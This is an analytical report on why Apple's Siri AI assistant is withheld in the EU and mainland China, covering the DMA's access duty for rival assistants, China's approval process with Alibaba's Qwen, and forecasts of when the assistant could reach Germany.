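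Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* points out that Android phone makers already vet some assistants and give them deeper access. Apple doesn't license iOS to other phone makers, so opening it to rival assistants would probably be a bigger change. iOS also doesn't let one app draw over another, which prevents scams that cover a real banking app with a fake login box. Apple would need to preserve that protection while giving rivals a convenient way to show their answers.

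But Apple might not have to open everything on the Android list. Sullivan describes Siri AI as acting through an "App Toolbox", and Apple has invited developers to connect their apps to it. This sounds closer to Android's list of permitted tasks than to screen automation. If Siri AI doesn't operate apps by imitating the user's taps, Apple could argue that rivals have no right to operate them that way either.

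### What would allow a firmer judgement

The evidence supports Apple's claim that it would be dangerous to give any app this access after a single consent screen, but not the stronger claim that rivals can't have equal access safely. An assistant that was vetted, had narrow permissions and had to ask before sending messages or spending money would probably pose risks similar to those Apple already accepts with Siri AI. The overall risk would still be somewhat higher, because more companies would hold people's data.

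Without results for Siri AI in the kind of test that Dziemian and colleagues ran, nobody outside Apple can tell whether a particular rival would be more or less safe. It would also help to know exactly when Siri AI must ask the user before acting and what data Apple's intermediary would pass on.

The Commission hasn't said whether it would allow the Android certification system on the iPhone, and the conditions for certification are still broad. Google has until 1 February 2027 to publish draft terms, which should show how strict the test for rival assistants would be.

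## Why Siri AI is missing in mainland China

Siri AI is missing in mainland China because a company needs approval before it can offer a generative AI service to the public there. Apple does not cite the safety of rival assistants as a reason.

According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), published in June, Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features would not be available in China "while Apple works through regulatory requirements". Apple did not name a law, a regulator or a date. Siri AI was still unavailable there in early December, but regulators had approved a core set of older Apple Intelligence features, which Apple planned to release on Chinese iPhones that month.

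### What the Chinese rules require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

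The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet. *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (Sellers, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that companies must register both large language models and the services that use them. The website Noqta adds that services must follow strict content-filtering rules.

A phone maker also needs approval from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones as telecoms equipment. The CAC cleared Apple Intelligence in July, but Apple needed further clearance before launching it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The ministry then gave Apple permits to add two families of Alibaba models to its iPhones.

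Accounts differ on how strictly China treats foreign models. 9to5Mac says the law only permits partnering with a Chinese AI company. Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones* says services must run on models and infrastructure built by locally licensed companies, which rules out Apple's usual AI partners. The Interim Measures do not ban foreign models outright, so these accounts may be more accurate about how regulators apply the rules than about the text. Apple Intelligence also has its own filing number in the ministry's records, so being a foreign company did not by itself disqualify Apple.

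Google's involvement may still be keeping Siri AI out of mainland China, though Apple has not said so. *WWDC 2026* (Deng, 2026) describes Siri AI's conversations as powered by Google's Gemini, and China blocks Google's services. Apple describes the models as its own, built with Google's help, but it isn't clear that a Chinese regulator would care about the distinction.

In March 2026, Apple Intelligence features briefly appeared on some mainland iPhones. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman suggested that Apple had switched them on by mistake, partly because the system seemed to rely on Google's reverse image search. After the incident, which City News Service covered in *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official*, Apple said that a launch depended on regulatory approval.

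### How Apple Intelligence won approval

On 15 July, the CAC announced that it had registered seven on-device AI services for smartphones. Apple Intelligence was among them, along with services from Huawei and OPPO, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026). ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* noted that the approval covered only iPhones.

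The ministry's step became public on 14 October, when it published updated licence records for the iPhone Duo that listed filing numbers for Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang. Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said the next day that Apple Intelligence had approval for the Chinese market but that the AI-powered Siri would not be in the first release. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports the remarks and the records.

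The filing numbers appear to contain dates. If so, Apple's is 16 June 2025, about 13 months before the CAC announced the registration. That would fit Noqta's account that Apple and Alibaba reached their agreement in February 2025 and Beijing's evaluation then delayed the launch for more than a year.

Cook expected a test version in October, but testing began on 4 November Beijing time, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 30 October that Apple had set a December launch on iPhones.

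### Which partners are confirmed

Alibaba is the only Chinese partner that both sides have confirmed. Alibaba told Reuters in July that its Qwen model would power text and image features, and TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026) reports Apple's confirmation in the autumn. Much of the other reporting relies on unnamed sources.

| Question | Confirmed | Reported |
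|---|---|---|
| What does Alibaba do? | It supplies Qwen for Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence | It has built the main system |
| What does Baidu do? | Apple has not described a role for it | It contributes on a smaller scale |
| Does Apple use a model of its own? | Apple Intelligence has its own filing number | Apple trained a model for China with Alibaba's support |
| When does it launch? | December 2026, on iPhones | Other devices follow after separate approvals |

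The evidence on Baidu is mixed. In July an unnamed source told Reuters that Apple would use models from both companies, and MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) mentions an earlier report that Baidu would have the smaller role. Techlicious says Baidu has confirmed that it is working with Apple, but in December MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still described Baidu's involvement as "reported".

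The claim about Apple's own model matters more for Siri AI. If it is true, Apple already has a Chinese model on which it might one day build a version of Siri AI without Google. The claim comes from unnamed sources in *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, an August article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The separate filing number fits the claim but doesn't prove it, since the number might refer to Apple's service as a whole.

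### What mainland iPhone owners will get

The December release includes tools for rewriting and summarising text, removing objects from photos, translating conversations and searching photos by description. It also includes Genmoji, Apple's custom emoji. The phone and Siri must both be set to Simplified Chinese or English.

Qwen does what OpenAI's ChatGPT does in other countries. It answers broader questions put to Siri, analyses images and drafts text from scratch. Users access it with a Qwen account or through Apple's sign-in system. Someone in Chengdu could ask the older Siri a general question and get an answer from Qwen, but couldn't ask it to find a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message, because that is a Siri AI feature.

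MacDailyNews also reports that cloud requests will go to servers in China, not to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple relies on Private Cloud Compute when it argues that Siri AI can safely work with private data. To bring Siri AI to the mainland, Apple would probably have to run a version of that system there or explain why a local substitute is just as safe.

iPads, Macs and Vision Pros are still waiting for approval, according to MacDailyNews. The position of the Mac is a little confusing, because The Standard reported in August that Apple had published a guide for "eligible" Mac users in the mainland on connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools. A published guide does not amount to approval for the full set of features.

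The long wait has left Apple behind Huawei, Xiaomi and OPPO, which already offer generative AI on their phones. Even so, ChannelNews reports that iPhone shipments in China rose by more than 24% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, before any of Apple's AI features had officially arrived there.

### Chinese iPhones abroad and foreign iPhones in China

The December launch will end the general block on iPhones bought in mainland China, and older compatible phones will also get the core features. However, Apple says new Apple Intelligence features will stay unavailable in China while it works through regulatory requirements, so Siri AI will still be missing.

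The restrictions on an iPhone bought in mainland China apparently still apply abroad. MacDailyNews reports that these phones, which have model numbers ending in CH/A, will download a local content filter and stay on the Chinese version even when their owners travel. A student who buys an iPhone in Chengdu and moves to London would then have the core features but not Siri AI, while a classmate with a British iPhone would have both.

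The restrictions don't affect visitors with foreign phones and accounts. The least certain case is a mainland resident with a Chinese account and a phone bought abroad, because Apple has not said whether that phone will get the core features in the December launch.

The restriction doesn't cover Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, because Apple's rule applies only to "China mainland". Apple's support page lists some features for Hong Kong and Taiwan, such as voicemail summaries in Traditional Chinese. It doesn't list any for Macau, so the rule's wording is the only evidence that Macau is exempt.

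Where the phone was bought matters in these places too. A Hong Kong resident who bought her iPhone there and uses a Hong Kong account should keep Siri AI on a day trip to Shenzhen. If she had bought the phone in Shenzhen, she would not have Siri AI even in Hong Kong.

### What Traditional Chinese changes

The 27.3 update is due to add Traditional Chinese to Siri AI. This mostly helps people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, who can currently use the assistant only in another language. They have been able to use the rest of Apple Intelligence in Traditional Chinese since November 2025 (Apple, 2025).

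iOS 27.3 doesn't bring Siri AI to mainland China, where language was never the main obstacle. A mainland iPhone set to English still doesn't have Siri AI, and Apple Intelligence remained unavailable there even after it gained Simplified Chinese. Owners who switch a mainland iPhone to Traditional Chinese might even lose the new core features, which require Simplified Chinese or English.

For the same reason, adding Simplified Chinese to Siri AI would do little for users in mainland China until regulators approved the assistant. It would help people who use that script elsewhere, such as in Singapore, where iPhone owners can use Siri AI but not in Simplified Chinese.

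### How the Chinese and EU obstacles differ

Apple says regulation prevents it from offering Siri AI in the EU and in mainland China. The EU dispute is about what Apple must give to others once it launches Siri AI, whereas in China the question is whether Apple may launch it.

| Question | European Union | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| What is the obstacle? | Apple would have to give rival assistants equivalent access to the phone | Apple needs approval to offer the service |
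| Could Apple launch without settling it? | Yes, but it would risk a fine | No |
| Which devices lack Siri AI? | iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch | All |
| Does it matter who built the AI model? | Not for the interoperability duty | Probably a great deal |
| What about the rest of Apple Intelligence? | Most of it is available | A core set is due on iPhones in December |
| What could remove the obstacle? | A way to give rivals access that the Commission accepts, or a change in the duty | Approval for Siri AI, probably with local models and servers |

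A solution for the EU would therefore do little for China, and vice versa. The Trusted System Agent that Apple proposed in Brussels would control how rivals reach a user's data, but CAC registration serves a different purpose. A version of Siri AI built on Qwen might be easier to approve in China, but it would raise the same question in the EU about equal access for rivals.

The EU obstacle doesn't affect the Mac because the gatekeeper duties don't cover macOS. The Chinese rules apply to the AI service itself, whatever device it runs on, so they cover the Mac too.

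Apple's part in the delay is also different, because in China it can't launch first and argue about compliance afterwards. It can still choose when to seek approval and what to submit, but it has not said whether it has asked regulators to approve Siri AI.

Apple has not given a date for Siri AI in mainland China. The core features will have taken about two and a half years to launch there after their announcement in June 2024, including five months between the CAC's registration and the planned launch. Siri AI could take less time, since Apple now has a local partner and has been through the process once. But it answers open-ended questions, searches private messages and acts inside apps, so regulators have far more to assess than with a photo cleanup tool.

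## When Siri AI might reach Germany and the rest of the EU

As of 7 December 2026, Apple had given no date for bringing Siri AI to iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU, or for supporting German. Forecasters most often name March 2027, mainly because an earlier delay ended in spring.

### What Apple has announced

In June, Apple said it had no timeline for bringing Siri AI to the EU, and its newsroom shows no change since then. On 21 November, the newest entry on Apple's list of AI news was about the start of HomeView sales. Apple's newsroom for EU readers carried items that month on games, podcasts and App Store awards, but nothing on Siri AI. mobiFlip still had no news about the EU on 1 December, and the release candidate on 7 December kept the exclusion in place.

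In August, Apple described Siri AI on its Irish website as "not initially available" on the three excluded devices. The word "initially" suggests that Apple intends to launch it on them later, but doesn't commit Apple to doing so.

### The talks since June

At the start of the talks, on 9 June, the Commission said that exempting Apple from its interoperability duties was "not an option", MacRumors reported. Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen discussed Siri AI in a video call on 30 June, and *Tim Cook and EU tech chief hold virtual meeting over Siri AI* (Mendes, 2026) covered it the same day.

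MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the two discussed how Apple could release Siri AI in the EU while complying with its digital rules. An EU spokesperson said only that they had a constructive exchange on "topics of common interest" and that work on these was continuing. Stanciuc noted that neither side said what they had agreed, and took the wording to mean that they had agreed very little. Cook was about to step down as chief executive, so he would not be running Apple by the time it had to carry out any deal.

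The next public sign was the softer sentence in a footnote to Apple's HomeView announcement on 13 October. In June, Apple had been looking for a path forward that preserved its users' privacy and security, but the October sentence mentioned neither. The omission could mean Apple had become more flexible, but a footnote is weak evidence of a change in policy.

The most hopeful report comes from Malte Kirchner, who presents the German podcast *Apfelfunk*. He said he had heard on the sidelines of an Apple event that the outlook was better than the footnote suggested. Schwuchow passed this on in his mobiFlip comment piece of 2 November and guessed that a settlement over alternative app stores had cleared the way. That settlement concerns a different duty under the DMA, so it may have improved the mood without resolving what access rival assistants must get.

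Kirchner's remark is hearsay, at least as mobiFlip reported it. Schwuchow doesn't name the person who made it or say whether that person knew about the talks. Six days later, he wrote in another article that Apple was said to be optimistic, a firmer claim than Kirchner's. Neither Apple nor the Commission has confirmed it.

### Gurman's forecast

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg wrote in his 4 October newsletter that another five months would be the "absolutely ideal" scenario, according to Martin on the French site iPhoneSoft, which points to a launch in March 2027. Martin adds that even this might be too optimistic, because Apple still had to make progress in its talks with the Commission. Van Genabith also calls five months the best case, and writes that the launch could take months, "if at all".

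March is therefore the earliest month Gurman considered realistic, but he didn't predict that Siri AI would arrive then. Retellings can easily lose this distinction. One headline in van Genabith's article gives the wait as at least five months, and another gives it as at least half a year.

The articles reporting the forecast don't attribute the five months to anyone at Apple or the Commission. Gurman compares the delay with the one for Apple Intelligence, which reached EU iPhones about five months after its American launch, so he may have taken the figure from there. If he is right that Apple is using the delay to pressure Brussels, the date depends partly on how long Apple thinks the pressure is worthwhile.

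### mobiFlip's forecast

Schwuchow gave a more definite forecast in mobiFlip's *Apple: Wann Siri AI nach Deutschland kommen könnte* (8 November 2026). He expects Siri AI to leave beta in March 2027 with iOS 27.5 and to reach the EU at the same time, though he thinks it will start there as a beta. He thinks Germany will probably get the finished version only when people are already talking about iOS 28, which he expects Apple to present in June.

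Martin names iOS 27.4 for the same month, and the two writers disagree only about the version number. Schwuchow points out that iOS 27.1 barely existed, so this year's version numbers are one ahead of the usual pattern.

Schwuchow openly calls his forecast a guess. The table separates its steps.

| Step | What supports it | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI won't reach Germany's iPhones in 2026 | 27.3 is probably the year's last big update, and it neither adds German nor ends the EU exclusion | Evidence |
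| Apple Intelligence reached the EU with a spring update | Apple released it there with iOS 18.4 in 2025 | Evidence, but about another product |
| Siri AI will leave beta in spring 2027 | Apple Intelligence started in Germany with a spring update | Analogy |
| The EU launch will happen at the same time | The same precedent | Analogy |
| The talks are going well | A remark at an Apple event | Hearsay |

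The Apple Intelligence precedent gives no reason to expect that Siri AI will be finished by spring. Schwuchow himself says that Apple Intelligence was still a beta when it started in Germany, so Apple has already launched an unfinished product in the EU in spring.

Ending the beta wouldn't remove the obstacle in the EU either, because Apple's interoperability duty applies whether or not Siri AI is finished. Siri AI could leave beta in March and remain unavailable in the EU, or launch there while still in beta.

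The forecast can't originally have been based on the talks either. On 9 September, before Apple's new wording and Kirchner's remark, Schwuchow was already hoping for a full release in spring 2027. By 13 October he had settled on iOS 27.5, again by comparison with Apple Intelligence. The new wording and the remark may have made him more confident in the forecast.

The 9 September article, mobiFlip's *Deutschland ist nicht dabei* (2026), also wrongly announced in its headline that Siri AI would come to the EU in October. Apple had said that the assistant would add five languages that month, including French, Portuguese and Spanish, as Engadget reported the same day. Schwuchow took this to mean a launch in three EU countries, but Apple had not mentioned any new countries.

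EU iPhones still didn't get Siri AI when the five new languages arrived on 26 October, as AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) notes.

Schwuchow makes a similar inference in November, when he writes that he expects Siri AI "in the EU and thus in Germany". The inference holds for regional availability, but he doesn't say whether the assistant would speak German, although he had assumed on 2 November that it would.

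### How earlier delays ended

Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and said later that month that it would withhold the features from the EU because of the DMA. On 28 October, the day the features launched in the United States, Apple said they would come to iPhones and iPads in the EU in April 2025. They arrived there on 31 March 2025 with iOS 18.4, which also added German.

The delay lasted a little over nine months from Apple's warning to the release. The same interval from 8 June 2026 ends in mid-March 2027. The wait after the American launch was about five months, and a similar wait this time would put Siri AI on EU iPhones in mid-February. The precedent fits a date in early 2027 but is too imprecise to determine the month. Because Gurman and Schwuchow both draw on it, their agreement on March is weaker support than two independent forecasts would be.

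There are reasons to doubt that Siri AI will follow the same course. In 2024 Apple gave EU customers about five months' notice. Schwuchow thought Apple might do the same in 2026 by confirming a 2027 launch before the end of the year, but it had not done so by 7 December. The Next Web noted in June that Apple had given no timeline, and described the delay as the second for Apple's AI features in Europe. Apple could still launch in March at shorter notice, but the comparison with 2024 becomes less convincing with each week that passes without an announcement.

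The products also differ, because Apple Intelligence arrived in 2025 without the new Siri, which Apple had postponed everywhere. Europeans got tools for rewriting text and editing photos, and an older Siri that couldn't search their messages or carry out tasks across their apps. Apple and the Commission therefore probably didn't have to settle their current dispute over how much of that access to messages and apps rivals must get.

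Other features that Apple withheld under the DMA had different outcomes.

| Feature | Apple held it back from | Outcome in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | June 2024 | Arrived in spring 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring | June 2024 | Still missing in summer 2026 |
| Live translation with AirPods | September 2025 | Arrived in December 2025 |

iPhone Mirroring lets people see and control their iPhone from a Mac. Apple held it back in the same announcement as Apple Intelligence, yet Reuters still listed it among the withheld features two years later. Mitchell (2026), in *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27*, describes the same split among the iOS 18 features, some of which came months late while others never arrived.

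Siri AI resembles iPhone Mirroring more than the photo tools. Apple said in September 2025 that it had found no secure way to offer mirroring on other companies' devices without putting all the data on the iPhone at risk, and it makes much the same argument about rival assistants. But Siri AI matters far more to Apple's business than mirroring does, so Apple has a stronger reason to find a solution.

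Olma (2026), in *Siri AI in der EU*, gives another reason to expect an eventual release. He argues that Siri AI changes the foundations of iOS and isn't a feature Apple can simply switch on and off, so he doubts that Apple can maintain a separate European version for long. His argument gives little indication of whether the release will come in March.

### What a release in March would require

Siri AI can reach EU iPhones in March only if Apple has a way of giving rivals access that the Commission accepts, or at least doesn't challenge. Apple said in June that none of its engineers were working on one, and according to Gruber, Apple's intermediary could take up to two years to build. Unless Apple started soon afterwards and worked much faster than that, the full system won't be ready by spring.

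The Commission could accept a gradual rollout, as it did when it set Google's deadlines for Android. But if it started the same formal procedure for Apple in December, it might not decide until June 2027. A March launch would more likely come from an informal agreement, perhaps one that let Apple start with fewer features.

Schwuchow asks whether the EU would get all of Siri AI's functions, and whether Apple would then withhold the new ones it is likely to present with iOS 28. EU users could therefore still lack some features after a launch there, particularly actions inside apps.

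Siri AI could reach the EU in March, but that looks closer to the earliest plausible date than to the most likely one. It should appear in EU test versions before it launches there. EU testers could try Apple Intelligence on their iPhones in February 2025, more than a month before its release, and this autumn's new Siri AI languages also spent more than a month in testing. If the first betas of the spring update still exclude the EU, a March launch will be much less likely.

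### Why Germany needs two changes

Someone with an iPhone in Germany can speak German to Siri AI only after Apple releases the assistant on EU iPhones and adds German to its languages. Apple could make these changes together, as it did with iOS 18.4, or months apart.

| What Apple changes | iPhone in Germany | Mac in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No Siri AI | Siri AI in another language |
| The EU release only | Siri AI in another language | Siri AI in another language |
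| German support only | No Siri AI | Siri AI in German |
| Both | Siri AI in German | Siri AI in German |

If Siri AI came to the EU without German support, a user in Hamburg could get it on her iPhone by switching the whole phone to English, French or another supported language. Someone who already uses their phone in English wouldn't have to change anything, but many people would probably keep their German menus and the older Siri.

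If Apple added German without bringing Siri AI to iPhones in the EU, she still couldn't use Siri AI on her iPhone, but she could speak German to it on her Mac. German speakers in Zurich could also do so on their iPhones.

iPads in Germany face the same two conditions as iPhones. An Apple Watch would follow the iPhone it is paired with.

Olma found in September that Siri AI appeared on an iPhone in the EU when he signed in with an American App Store account. He could still update apps from the German store, but several of his subscriptions and purchases were missing, and he concluded that the workaround was unusable in the long run. His test supports the earlier hints that the account's country matters, but he ran it the day before iOS 27 came out, and Apple could have blocked the workaround since.

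Elsewhere in the EU, people in Ireland, France and Spain need only the regional release, because Siri AI already works in their main languages. Austria, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden are in the same position as Germany. Speakers of Polish, Greek or Finnish may have the longest wait, since even Apple Intelligence doesn't support those languages yet. If Siri AI were released in the EU in March, they could use it on their iPhones only in a foreign language.
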